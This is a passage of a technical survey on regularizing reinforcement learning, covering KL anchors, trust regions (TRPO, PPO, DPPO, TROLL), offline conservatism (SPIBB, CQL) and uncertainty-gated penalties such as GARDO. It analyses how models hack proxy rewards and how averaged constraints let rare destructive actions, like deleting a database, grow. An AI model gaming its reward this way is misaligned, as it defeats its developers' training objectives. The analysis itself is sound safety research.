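The game makes sense only if the reference earns a negative average reward, since otherwise the agent could deploy the reference and collect reward forever. The researchers therefore subtract the reference's average reward and a further margin ρ. The developer still has to choose ρ, which largely determines β. If rewards under the reference are normally distributed with standard deviation v, the condition gives β = v²/(2ρ) and a KL divergence of 2ρ²/v². Halving ρ therefore doubles β and cuts the KL divergence to a quarter.

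In the experiments, the reward was the length of a story that began "Once upon a time", and a language model judged whether it was coherent. For Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, the method found policies near the point where making stories longer began to reduce coherence a lot. A search over a fixed grid of β values with the same number of training runs sometimes missed this region.

Some of the chosen policies were easy to detect. A monitor that had trained its own copy needed an average of 5.3 stories to detect the Llama policy at ρ = 0.1, but only 1.1 for Qwen. At the 5% false-alarm rate used in these tests, detection after about one story implies a drift of roughly 3 nats or more per story.

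### What an average KL hides

All of these methods set one β or one threshold from an average over contexts. Suppose the policy has drifted by 2 nats in each of 99 contexts and by 40 nats in one risky context. The average is

(99 · 2 + 40) / 100 = 2.38 nats

A controller with a target of 6 nats computes an error of −60%, clips it to −20% and lowers β by 2% in all 100 contexts, including the risky one. It wouldn't raise β until the drift in the risky context exceeded 402 nats. PID control doesn't solve this, because it responds to the same average drift.

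In robot experiments, a controller can lower the average safety cost while the tail gets worse. *Saute RL* (2022) reports that on Car Goal, a simulated driving task, the average cost was 19.9 without any constraint and 13.7 with a PID-controlled multiplier, but the 99th percentile rose from 68 to 83.

The developer could choose a lower target, but this would restrict every context. For small drifts, the KL divergence is inversely proportional to the square of β. If that held here, reducing the risky context from 40 nats to 2 would require a β about 4.5 times as large. The other 99 contexts would then fall from 2 nats to 0.1, and the policy would lose most of what it had learned.

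Separate controllers for risky and safe contexts would avoid this trade-off. The controller for the risky group would measure 40 nats, compare it with a target of perhaps 1, and raise only its own β. But risky contexts are rare. If 1% of prompts are risky, a batch of 200 contains two risky prompts on average, and 13% of batches contain none. The risky-group controller would therefore have to average over many batches and would respond slowly. A controller for each prompt would be even less practical, because training may revisit a prompt only a few times.

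### A reference that follows the policy

Instead of changing β, a developer can move the reference. Periodic resets, which raised the gold win rate in several of Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, do this in jumps. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, do it gradually, with an exponential moving average of the model's parameters θ:

θ_anchor ← η · θ_anchor + (1 − η) · θ

The best setting tested was η = 0.99 with an update every 10 training steps, so the anchor reflects roughly the last 1,000 steps.

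Their analysis shows how such an anchor differs from a fixed one. Consider one direction in parameter space. Let α be the learning rate, g the pull of the reward in that direction, and λ how sensitive the policy's outputs are to it. If g and λ change slowly and the anchor moves at every step, the gap between the model and its anchor settles at

α · g / (1 − η + αβλ)

With a fixed reference (η = 1), the gap settles at g/(βλ), where the penalty balances the reward and the model stops moving. With a moving anchor, the model continues at a fraction (1 − η)/(1 − η + αβλ) of its unpenalized speed. For η = 0.99 and αβλ = 0.09, that fraction is 10%, so a penalized run drifts as far as an unpenalized one if it is ten times as long. A very large β can also make training unstable, which happens when αβλ exceeds 1 + η.

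Zhang and Ba tested the method on tasks with known correct answers. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.9% with the method and 50.8% with ordinary GRPO. When they trained Qwen 2.5 3B to answer questions with a search engine, the moving anchor alone raised average accuracy from 31.2% to 34.8%. Computing the KL divergence over the most likely tokens, instead of only the sampled one, raised it further to 42.3%, so the way they computed the penalty mattered more than the choice of anchor. Full fine-tuning collapsed without a small penalty, which did not happen in the recipes that set β to zero.

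Zhang and Ba recommend penalizing each token only for its own divergence, whereas Yao and colleagues had better results when the update also included the divergence of later tokens. Zhang and Ba base their advice partly on a comparison with WARP, an earlier method with an averaged anchor and a penalty on the whole response, which reached only 10.6% on the search tasks. WARP also differs from their method in other ways, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the update should include later tokens' divergence.

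A moving anchor can fail to preserve safe behaviour because it follows the policy as it changes. If training raises the probability of deleting a database from one in a billion to 1%, the anchor eventually assigns deletion a probability of about 1% too, after which there is no penalty for keeping it there.

### Why trust regions limit each update

Trust regions address a different problem. A developer can estimate how good an action is only in states that the current policy visits. An update changes the policy's actions, and the new actions lead to different states, where the estimates may be wrong. If the update is small, the policy still visits mostly the same states and the estimates remain useful.

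Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration, from 2002, makes updates small by mixing policies:

π_new(a|s) = (1 − α) · π_old(a|s) + α · π′(a|s)

Here π′ chooses the actions that currently look best. The estimated gain grows in proportion to α, while the possible loss from visiting different states grows with α². A small enough α therefore guarantees an improvement whenever π′ has a positive estimated gain. The mixture also limits the change in every state, so with α = 0.1, no action's probability can change by more than 10 percentage points.

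*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), known as TRPO, extends this idea to neural networks, which can't easily be mixed. *Reinforcement Learning with Options and State Representation* (2024) presents its guarantee as the analogue of the one for conservative policy iteration:

J(π) ≥ L(π) − C · max_s KL(π_old(·|s) ‖ π(·|s))

J is the true average of the reward used in training, L is the estimate based on the old policy's states, and C is a constant. Because the maximum is over all states, the KL divergence should in theory be limited in each one. Enforcing that is impractical, so the algorithm instead maximizes L while keeping the average KL divergence below a threshold δ. The paper calls this a heuristic and reports that it performed about as well as limiting the maximum.

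Here too, the average can hide a large change in one state. If the KL divergence is 0.005 nats in 99 states and 0.5 in one, the average is just under 0.01, so the update passes a limit of 0.01. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same substitution for language models. Its guarantee depends on the maximum over prompts, but its algorithm limits the average over a batch.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived both kinds of guarantee for text. They measure change by total variation, the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. For responses of up to T tokens and rewards between −1 and 1, the estimate L can overstate the improvement by at most

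2 · T · (T − 1) · D_max²

where D_max is the largest total variation in any state. With 1,000 tokens, keeping this error below 0.01 would require D_max to be below 0.00007. No useful training run could obey such a limit.

The other bound is 4 times the average total variation, summed over the tokens of a response. Suppose one response in a thousand reaches a state where the update moves 20% of the probability to a destructive command. The average total variation is then 0.0002, and the bound on the error is 0.0008. This bound is correct for average reward, because the reward can't fall below −1. But it doesn't cover harm that the reward leaves out. Even the limit on the maximum protects only against errors in estimating the training reward, so an update that satisfies it can still be a step toward reward hacking.

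### Limits at each token

PPO replaced TRPO's constraint with clipping. For each sampled token, let r be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

PPO clips its objective using r, the ratio of a token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. With ε = 0.2, the incentive to raise the probability of a token with positive advantage ends at r = 1.2, and the incentive to lower the probability of one with negative advantage ends at r = 0.8. Clipping applies at every token, but it doesn't measure how much the whole distribution has changed.

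Qi and colleagues argue that PPO's clipping of the probability ratio is too strict for rare tokens and too lenient for common ones. Raising a token's probability from 0.01% to 1% gives a ratio of 100, far outside the clipping range, although it moves only about 1% of the total probability. Lowering a token's probability from 99% to 80% moves 19% but gives a ratio of 0.81, which PPO allows.

Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) ignores a token's gradient when the update would push the token's probability further in the direction it has already moved and the divergence at that position exceeds a threshold. The simplest measure of divergence is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. A follow-up, *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026), describes this as replacing PPO's limit on the relative shift with a limit on the absolute shift.

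To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time. A stable method should eventually solve all of them. Methods without a trust region collapsed, while DPPO came close to a perfect score. The choice of anchor also mattered, because of the mismatch between the model in training and the copy that generates its text. DPPO was stable when it measured divergence from the generating copy's probabilities, but collapsed when it used probabilities recomputed by the training software instead.

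In the same setting, the researchers stabilized an unstable method by blocking updates only when the response had a negative advantage and the token's probability had fallen by at least 50 percentage points. These updates made up at most 0.5% of the total, but blocking them prevented the collapse. Raising the threshold to 80 points did not prevent it. This is encouraging for selective anchoring, since no general constraint was needed. However, the rule selects updates by their size, which is easy to measure, whereas a risk signal would have to select contexts by how dangerous they are.

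In larger runs with Qwen3 models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned mathematics faster than GRPO with clipping and avoided the collapses that affected the other methods. It also raised reward-model scores faster, but this result is ambiguous for safety because a proxy reward can rise faster through either faster learning or faster reward hacking.

Qi and colleagues regard clipping as too cautious about exploratory tokens, but that caution also gives some protection against rare harmful ones. Suppose the database deletion in the earlier example is a single token with a probability of one in a billion. If clipping at a ratio of 1.2 held exactly, raising that probability to 1% would take at least 89 updates. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, DPPO wouldn't restrict the deletion until its probability reached 10%.

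Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, enforce a KL limit at each token directly. Otto and colleagues had earlier done this for robot control, with a final step that projects the policy's output in each state back into the allowed region. The version for language models takes the updated policy π̃ and finds the closest distribution whose KL divergence from the old policy is at most ε:

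π ∝ π_old^(η/(η+1)) · π̃^(1/(η+1))

The multiplier η is zero if the update is already within the limit, and otherwise just large enough to satisfy it. Anchored Decoding uses the same formula, with its safe model in place of π_old. Each token gets its own multiplier, as the theory of pointwise limits predicts, although ε is the same everywhere. Storing the full vocabulary for every token would take too much memory, so the method keeps only the most likely tokens, usually five to ten, which account for 99.999% of the probability.

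The projection preserves the gradient of tokens beyond the limit, which clipping discards, and this seems to help. For Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO, TROLL raised accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 64.0% to 69.1%. On code, the gains across model sizes were 7 to 18 percentage points. Becker and colleagues found that the projection affected about as many tokens as clipping did, so the projection wasn't simply a stricter limit. A program computed the rewards for all of these tasks.

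### How small steps add up

A trust region limits how far each update can move from the previous policy, not from the starting point. The total drift can therefore be far larger than the sum of the individual KL divergences. For a normal distribution with a fixed spread, shifting the mean by m standard deviations gives a KL divergence of m²/2, so a shift of 0.14 standard deviations is a step of about 0.01 nats. After 100 such steps in the same direction, the mean has moved by 14 standard deviations, and the KL divergence from the starting point is about 100 nats. If the steps went in random directions, it would be about 1 nat, but a constant reward tends to push the policy in the same direction.

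Trust regions nonetheless now get much of the attention that the KL penalty used to receive. Lambert attributes this to the same mismatch, which does the most damage in long agent runs. In the Tmax runs, instability grew once an agent took more than 10 turns and was absent below 5. A trust region around the generating copy is the right tool for this problem, but it doesn't limit how far the final model can end up from the one the developer started with.

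TROLL's projection could also be used to address that question, because its formula doesn't require π_old to be the last policy or ε to be the same in every state. Replacing π_old with the fixed reference and using a limit ε(s) that shrinks in risky contexts would give a direct form of state-dependent anchoring, with no β to tune. Becker and colleagues didn't try this, and two difficulties would remain. The projection is applied only during training, so the deployed network stays within the limits only as far as an additional loss has trained it to. And even a tight KL limit can let rare actions become much more likely. At 0.02 nats, the probability of the database deletion could rise from one in a billion to 0.15%.

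## State-dependent constraints in offline and safe reinforcement learning

State-dependent anchoring is oldest and best tested in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy must learn only from a fixed set of records. A hospital, for example, might want to improve its treatment policy using the records of past patients, without experimenting on new ones. The reference is the behaviour policy, which produced the records.

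### Why offline learning has to be conservative

Most offline algorithms learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. They train it toward

r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the recorded next state, a′ is the action the new policy would take there, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The records contain s′ but may contain no example of a′. The network must then guess the value of a′, and the policy favours actions whose guessed values are too high.

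Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the estimates of their values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then about 1.5 on average. Training passes this error back to the value of the previous state, and with γ = 0.9 such errors can build up to about 14. In online training, the policy would try the overrated action and the estimate would be corrected when the reward was lower than expected, but offline training collects no new data that could correct it. The estimated value is therefore a kind of proxy reward, while the true reward is what the policy receives when deployed.

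Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested offline training on simulated robots with and without anchoring. They partly trained a policy for each robot, added noise to its actions and recorded a million steps at each of five noise settings. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the partly trained policy had a return of 1,202. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm without anchoring, had returns between 0.3 and 701 when trained on the recorded data. A similar algorithm with a KL penalty toward the behaviour policy had returns between 1,851 and 2,892. The learned values predicted actual performance poorly, so a developer can't use them to choose the penalty weight.

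### Copying the behaviour policy where data are thin

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposed a simple remedy, known as SPIBB. The algorithm counts how often each state-action pair appears in the records and compares the count with a threshold N_min. It also uses the records to estimate the average reward of each pair and the probability of each next state. It then improves the policy in repeated rounds:

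1. Calculate the value of every action under the current policy, using the estimated rewards and transitions.
2. In each state, give every action with fewer than N_min records exactly the probability it has under the behaviour policy.
3. Give all the remaining probability to the best of the well-recorded actions.

The rounds stop when the policy no longer changes.

In an invented example, the behaviour policy visited a state 200 times and chose among four actions. The threshold is 20 records. The last three columns show the probabilities after one improvement step under SPIBB and two related methods.

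| Action | Behaviour policy | Records | Estimated value | SPIBB | Capped variant | Soft-SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 120 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 60 | 0.7 | 90% | 98% | 88% |
| C | 8% | 16 | 0.2 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| D | 2% | 4 | 0.9 | 2% | 2% | 12% |

An unconstrained algorithm would always choose D, based on four records. If D is really worth 0.1 and the other estimates are right, that policy earns 0.1, the behaviour policy earns 0.53 and SPIBB earns 0.65. If D is really worth 0.9, SPIBB earns 0.66, which is 0.24 less than the unconstrained policy, because of its caution.

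The capped variant of SPIBB may lower the probability of an action with little data but not raise it. Laroche and colleagues have no safety guarantee for this variant, but it usually did better in their experiments. Behaviour policies tend to choose bad actions rarely, so dropping a rare action that looks bad is usually right. When a random policy collected the data, plain SPIBB did slightly better.

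Both versions restrict rare actions far more than a KL penalty does. In the earlier database example, if the records contain no deletions, SPIBB leaves the probability of deletion at one in a billion, however high its estimated value. Raising that probability to 1% would add only 0.15 nats to a KL penalty.

The guarantee for plain SPIBB is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true return falls short of the behaviour policy's by no more than

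(4 · V_max / (1 − γ)) · √((2/N_min) · log(2 · |S| · |A| · 2^|S| / δ)) − G

Here V_max is the largest possible return, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and G is the improvement that the estimated model predicts. A higher threshold tightens the bound but leaves fewer actions free to change, which lowers G.

The bound is extremely loose in practice. One test environment is a grid with 25 states, four actions, a maximum return of 1 and γ = 0.95. At 95% confidence and a threshold of 20, the bound's first term is 128. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 33 million records per state-action pair. The evidence that SPIBB is safe at practical thresholds therefore comes from experiments.

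Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid experiment 100,000 times with fresh data and measured the average return in the worst 1% of runs. Unconstrained learning improved on the behaviour policy on average, but its worst runs were disastrous, sometimes even with very large datasets, because some actions still appeared only once or twice. The capped variant outperformed the behaviour policy even in its worst runs.

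Two other cautious methods show what can go wrong. One lowers the reward for actions that are rare in the data. It did well on average at a penalty setting of 0.003, but it behaved like unconstrained learning at 0.002 and ignored the goal at 0.004. The other method optimizes for the worst environment consistent with the data. It learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where records were plentiful, and never went to the goal, which suggests that a policy that can choose its states may avoid uncertainty by not doing the task.

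In randomly generated environments with 50 states, the benefit of SPIBB depended on how good the behaviour policy was. When that policy was nearly optimal, only the SPIBB algorithms avoided large losses in the worst runs. Unconstrained learning was safe and performed better when the behaviour policy was poor, and SPIBB was then too cautious on small datasets.

The original SPIBB requires the behaviour policy's exact probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces them with estimates from the logged data, with little loss of performance. Developers of language models don't need such estimates, because they can compute the reference policy's probabilities exactly.

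### A budget weighted by error

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt. With a threshold of 20, an action with 19 records can't change at all, and one with 20 records can change completely. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced it with a budget in each state:

Σ_a e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

Here π_b is the behaviour policy, and e(s, a) bounds the estimation error and shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of records. SPIBB is the special case where e is infinite below the threshold and ε/2 above it.

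The last column of the table shows the result for e = 1/√N and ε = 0.2, where N is the number of records. Moving all the probability from A and C to B takes only part of the budget, and the algorithm uses the rest to raise D's probability from 2% to 12%. The policy earns 0.63 if D is worth 0.1, slightly less than SPIBB, and 0.72 if D is worth 0.9, slightly more than SPIBB.

When every action in a state has the same error e(s), the policy can move at most ε/(2e(s)) of its probability within the budget. Quadrupling the number of records therefore doubles the allowed change. The earlier limit on the KL divergence, e_max²/(2σ(s)²), gives the same rule. By Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by √(KL/2), a policy within that limit can move at most e_max/(2σ(s)) of its probability.

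But Soft-SPIBB is weaker against rare actions. If the records contain a single database deletion, raising the probability of that action to 1% uses about 0.01 of a budget of 0.2. Only an action with no records has an infinite error under this formula.

Soft-SPIBB's theoretical guarantees are also weaker than SPIBB's. For a single improvement step, Nadjahi and colleagues prove that the loss is at most ε · V_max/(1 − γ). In their main benchmark ε was 2, so the bound is at least twice the largest possible return and doesn't exclude any possible loss. The bound for repeated steps also assumes that the estimation error doesn't grow too fast from one step to the next, and it worsens with the cube of 1/(1 − γ). Soft-SPIBB still beat SPIBB in the random environments, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs.

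The two groups also tried neural-network versions on a simulated helicopter, where exact counts are impossible because states are continuous. They instead used pseudo-counts, which sum a state's similarity to each recorded state with the same action. With 10,000 records, an unconstrained network had the worst possible score in its worst 10% of runs. At their best settings, SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB did better in their worst 10% of runs than the behaviour policy did on average. Soft-SPIBB was also less sensitive to its setting than SPIBB was.

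Nadjahi and colleagues explain why an ordinary trust region can't replace these methods. A trust region around the fixed behaviour policy is too conservative where data are plentiful, while one that moves with the learned policy leads to the same final policy as unconstrained learning on the estimated model, which inherits the model's errors.

### Lowering values instead of constraining the policy

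Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes the value estimates and leaves the policy update alone. It adds a term to the loss for Q, averaged over the recorded states and actions:

β · [log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)) − Q(s, a_recorded)]

The first part is close to the highest value in the state, so minimizing it lowers the values of the most attractive actions. The second part raises the values of recorded actions. If the policy chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q), the gradient with respect to Q(s, a) is

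β · (π(a|s) − π_b(a|s))

Training therefore lowers the value of an action in proportion to how much more often the policy takes it than the behaviour policy did.

CQL is closer to anchoring than it looks. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the policy is a softmax over Q-values, the term CQL adds to the loss equals −log π(a_recorded|s), the same loss as in supervised fine-tuning on the recorded actions. Averaged over the data, this term differs from KL(π_b ‖ π) only by a constant. This KL is even less sensitive to rare actions than KL(π ‖ π_b), the direction usually used for anchoring. Raising the probability of the deletion from one in a billion to 1% adds only 0.01 nats to it.

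### Does the weight need to vary between states?

Showing that offline learning needs anchoring doesn't show that the anchoring should vary. Wu and colleagues compared a fixed penalty weight with one that a controller adjusted during training to keep the policy's average distance from the behaviour policy below a threshold. They searched five settings of each method and six learning rates. The fixed weight performed consistently but modestly better. At the recommended threshold, the controller kept raising the weight because the policy almost never satisfied the limit. Both methods used the same weight in every state, so the result is evidence against adjusting a global weight over time but doesn't test a state-dependent weight β(s).

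When the same study used KL as the distance, including later penalties in the value function raised the average return on all four robots by between 2% and 17%, compared with penalizing only the current action. This advantage required careful tuning. The result supports Yao and colleagues' finding in language models.

Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Soft Behavior Regularization*, derived a state-dependent weight from how often policies visit each state. The improvement of a new policy over the behaviour policy is an average over the states that the new policy visits, but the records come from the behaviour policy. Correcting for this multiplies the value in each state by

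w(s) = d_π(s) / d_b(s)

where d_π(s) and d_b(s) are the shares of time that the two policies spend in s. Leaving the value unscaled and dividing the penalty by w(s) instead gives a weight of α/w(s), where α is a constant.

The weight is smallest in states where data are scarce relative to the time the new policy spends there, which is the opposite of SPIBB's rule. A state with 1% of the records and 10% of the new policy's time has a weight of 0.1α, while a state with those shares reversed has a weight of 10α. Xu and colleagues describe this as giving the policy more freedom in states of high confidence, which doesn't quite match the formula.

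The resulting method, Soft Behavior-regularized Actor Critic (SBAC), averaged 76.4 on 15 robot datasets from D4RL, the standard offline benchmark, where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. BRAC+, an earlier method whose penalty also depends on the state, has results for only 12 of these, which exclude the three expert datasets. On those 12, SBAC averaged 68.5 and BRAC+ 54.8, while two methods with a uniform weight, CQL and F-BRC, averaged 52.4 and 58.1. SBAC was thus clearly ahead of both uniform methods, but BRAC+ scored between them.

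Apart from its weight, SBAC also differs from the others because it uses the values of the behaviour policy, which are easier to estimate, and its penalty omits the term that rewards randomness. Removing the state-dependent weight w(s) lowered the learning curves, so the weight did contribute, but Xu and colleagues do not quantify the effect.

Wang and colleagues, whose theory of pointwise limits appeared earlier, separate the effects better in their experiments. They first train one network on recorded data with a randomly chosen weight as an extra input, so that it learns a family of policies from cautious to bold. A second network then learns to pick, for each state, the weight whose action has the highest estimated value, and training continues with new experience. The table gives total scores on nine D4RL datasets, with the IQL algorithm as the starting point.

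| How the weight is set | Total score |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 718.3 |
| Changed gradually during training | 723.6 |
| Random, with the family of policies | 730.7 |
| Learned for each state | 772.0 |

The full method gains 53.7 points in total over the fixed weight, an average of 6 per dataset. Random weights account for 12.4 of these points, and choosing the weight well accounts for the other 41.3. Three quarters of those 41.3 points come from the three Hopper datasets.

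Wang and colleagues also tried a range of fixed weights, and the learned weights beat all of them. This is close to a convincing test, which would compare the learned weights with a single tuned β. However, the average learned weight also differed between datasets, with more caution where the recorded behaviour was better. Unless the fixed weights were tuned separately for each dataset, some of the gain may come from adapting to the dataset rather than to the state.

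In their maze experiment, the agent followed the shortest path at one crossing and moved at random at another during data collection. The trained policy mostly stayed close to the data at the first crossing and departed from it at the second. This shows that the second network responds to the quality of the reference. Anchoring on that basis is useful, but it differs from anchoring according to danger.

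Luo and colleagues learn β(s) in another way, which they call selective state-adaptive regularization. A network outputs a weight for each state, and training minimizes the average over recorded actions of

[log π(a|s) − C(s)] · β(s)

The threshold C(s) is the log-probability that the policy gives to an action n standard deviations from its mean. β(s) falls when the recorded action is closer to the mean than that and rises when it is further away. For most tasks with walking robots, n grows from 1 to as much as 3 during training, and β(s) can't exceed 1.5 times the original algorithm's fixed weight.

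This is in effect a separate controller for each state. It is practical even for rarely visited states because the network generalizes between similar ones. However, the network may also treat a rare dangerous state like the common safe ones around it. The method has no risk signal, since n is the same everywhere and β(s) responds only to distance from the data. A developer could add one by making n smaller in risky states.

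On 12 datasets with walking robots, the method raised CQL's total score from 1,030 to 1,139. It raised the total for TD3+BC, a simpler algorithm with a direct penalty on actions, from 1,001 to 1,117. The average gains were about 9 and 10 points per dataset, and training took 11% to 20% longer. Two thirds of TD3+BC's gain came from two Hopper datasets with mediocre behaviour policies, and its scores on the three expert datasets barely changed.

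It is impossible to say how much of this comes from β(s), because Luo and colleagues also anchored only to good recorded behaviour, chosen by total return or estimated advantage, and added a normalization layer to the value networks to prevent overestimation. When they compared β(s) with a fixed weight and kept the data selection, β(s) did better, but they report the result only as curves. Of these studies, the one by Wang and colleagues therefore gives the clearest figure for the effect of state-dependence, at most about 5 points per dataset on a scale where an expert scores 100.

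### When risk means cost

In safe reinforcement learning, each action has a reward and also a cost, which measures harm such as a robot hitting a pedestrian. The usual goal is to maximize the average return while keeping the average total cost below a limit d. To enforce the limit, the algorithm multiplies the cost by a single multiplier λ and subtracts the result from the reward, raising λ when the average total cost is above d.

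Like a target for the average KL divergence, a limit on the average cost can hide one very dangerous state among many safe ones.

Feasible Actor-Critic, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies the limit to each state instead. It maximizes the average over states of

V(s) − λ(s) · (V_c(s) − d)

where V(s) is the expected return from s, V_c(s) is the expected total cost from s, and a neural network outputs λ(s). If only one starting state is dangerous, λ(s) rises there and stays at zero for the others. If no policy can meet the limit from some state, λ(s) keeps growing, so very large values mark states that training can't make safe.

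λ(s) differs from β(s) in what it multiplies. A large λ(s) pushes the policy toward low cost, while a large β(s) pushes it toward the reference, whatever the reference does. In the earlier example, where the reference runs a destructive command 5% of the time, a very large β keeps the probability near 5%. With β = 0.2, a cost of 1 multiplied by λ = 2 lowers it to 0.04%, even if the proxy reward is 1 higher for running the command. If a developer can measure the harm of an action, subtracting it from the reward therefore works better than anchoring. The case for a larger β(s) is strongest where harm is likely but nobody can score it reliably.

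Cost estimates have the same weakness as value estimates. A policy trained only on a fixed dataset favours actions whose costs are underestimated, and these tend to be actions missing from the dataset. A learned λ(s) would stay low in such cases because the estimated costs would be within the limit.

### What carries over to language models

SPIBB keeps the reference policy's probabilities where there is little evidence and improves freely elsewhere. This idea applies directly to language models, but the visit counts SPIBB uses to measure evidence are too low to be useful. The state includes every token so far, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token responses. After the first few tokens of a response, nearly every state-action pair therefore has a count of zero or one. With a threshold of 20, SPIBB would copy the reference almost everywhere and learn next to nothing.

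Pseudo-counts could fill the gap, but they need a measure of similarity that accounts for danger. For a helicopter, nearby positions and speeds have similar consequences. But if similarity between text commands is based on wording, a thousand harmless records of "delete the test database" would make "delete the live database" look well tested, even though it is more dangerous.

Feedback is also sparser for language models. A walking robot in D4RL gets a reward at every step, which helps the algorithm estimate the value of each action. A language model often gets one score for a response of a thousand tokens, and GRPO doesn't estimate values for individual tokens. State-dependent weights may still work with sparse feedback. Rewards are also sparse in D4RL's maze tasks, where Luo and colleagues' full method raised CQL's total score from 294 to 407.

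Soft-SPIBB solves a small optimization problem over all actions in every state. This takes little computation with the grid's four actions or the helicopter's nine, but a lot with 100,000 tokens at every position. A developer could restrict the problem to the most likely tokens, as TROLL does, and copy the reference's probabilities for the rest. This would keep SPIBB's protection against rare actions, but the model would never learn a useful action that is unlikely under the reference.

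More fundamentally, the two settings differ in where their errors come from. In offline learning the recorded rewards are correct, and the estimates improve as records accumulate. A language model in reinforcement learning constantly collects new data, but a proxy scores it. If the language model finds a response that the reward model scores too highly, it may sample that response thousands of times and get the same wrong score each time. A SPIBB-style rule based on counts of these samples would then treat the estimate as nearly certain and remove the anchor exactly where the policy is hacking its reward. Wang and colleagues' method would fail in a similar way if the proxy reward replaced the estimated value, because the method picks the weight that leads to the highest score.

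The relevant count is the number of human comparisons of similar responses in the reward model's training data. Developers rarely have a direct measure of this, so they often estimate it from the disagreement among several reward models.

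## Penalties that depend on how uncertain the reward is

Reward models trained in the same way on the same data can score the same response very differently. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan measured this in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, using ten reward models built on Gemma 2B, a small open model. The table gives the average variance across the ten models, on a reward scale from 1 to 20.

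| Dataset | Variance of the preferred response's score | Variance of the gap between preferred and rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

Much of the disagreement in the middle column is harmless, because adding a constant to every score on a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy. Only disagreement about the gap between responses' scores matters. A β(x) based on disagreement about the raw scores would be almost as large for reasoning prompts as for safety prompts, although the variance of the gap is 17 times as large for safety prompts.

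### GARDO: penalizing only suspicious images

GARDO, He and colleagues' method for image models, applies a KL penalty only where the proxy reward looks suspiciously high. Most of its experiments start from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which turns random noise into an image in a series of small steps. In one task, the prompt asks for particular words in the image, such as the name on a shop sign. A program reads the image and lowers the reward from a maximum of 1 in proportion to the number of spelling errors. This reward ignores the rest of the picture, and without a penalty the model learned to produce noisy images with correctly spelled words and blurred backgrounds.

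To find such images, GARDO uses two auxiliary reward models. One rates visual appeal, and the other, ImageReward, predicts human preferences. For the proxy and for each auxiliary model, the code computes an image's win rate, which is the share of the batch that it outscores. The uncertainty score is

U = win rate under the proxy − average win rate under the two auxiliary models

An image that beats 95% of the batch on spelling, but only 20% on visual appeal and 10% on ImageReward, has a score of 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. An image with the opposite pattern has a large negative score and is not penalized, so U flags only images that the proxy may overrate. "Uncertainty" is a loose name for this, because U measures a conflict between spelling and looks, and the program may be correct that the spelling is perfect.

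The model generates 24 images for each prompt. The penalty (β = 0.04) initially applies to the 10% with the highest U, which is two or three images. This share grows by a tenth when the batch's average U is higher than in any of the last 20 epochs, and shrinks by a tenth when the average is lower than in all of them.

As defined, this rule can't detect hacking. Without ties, every comparison between two images has one winner, so the average win rate is just below 50% for any reward model, and the average U is zero. Ties in the proxy score make the average U negative. As more images reach a perfect spelling score, ties become more common, the average U falls, and the rule tends to shrink the penalized share. In practice, the share stayed around 10%.

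GARDO also resets the reference after 100 steps, or sooner if the KL loss exceeds 0.0001. A run of 600 steps therefore has at least six rounds. By the idealized rule for resets, six rounds at β = 0.04 end at the same optimum as a single round at β of about 0.007, even if the penalty applies to every image. With more rounds, the equivalent β is smaller.

Finally, GARDO multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from the most similar image in its group, which favours variety. The table shows the results for text rendering after 600 steps. HPSv3 and PickScore are models of human preference that are not used in training.

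| Training | Spelling (proxy) | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 21.82 | 18.2 |
| No penalty, no division by spread | 0.92 | 8.32 | 22.05 | 19.4 |
| Uniform β = 0.01, no division by spread | 0.86 | 9.89 | 22.45 | 21.3 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.91 | 9.22 | 22.41 | 19.9 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 22.41 | 21.6 |

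GARDO spelled almost as well as the unpenalized model and kept HPSv3 at its original level. The uniform penalty preserved HPSv3 slightly better but lost 6 points of spelling accuracy. It's hard to say how much the gate contributed to GARDO's strong trade-off.

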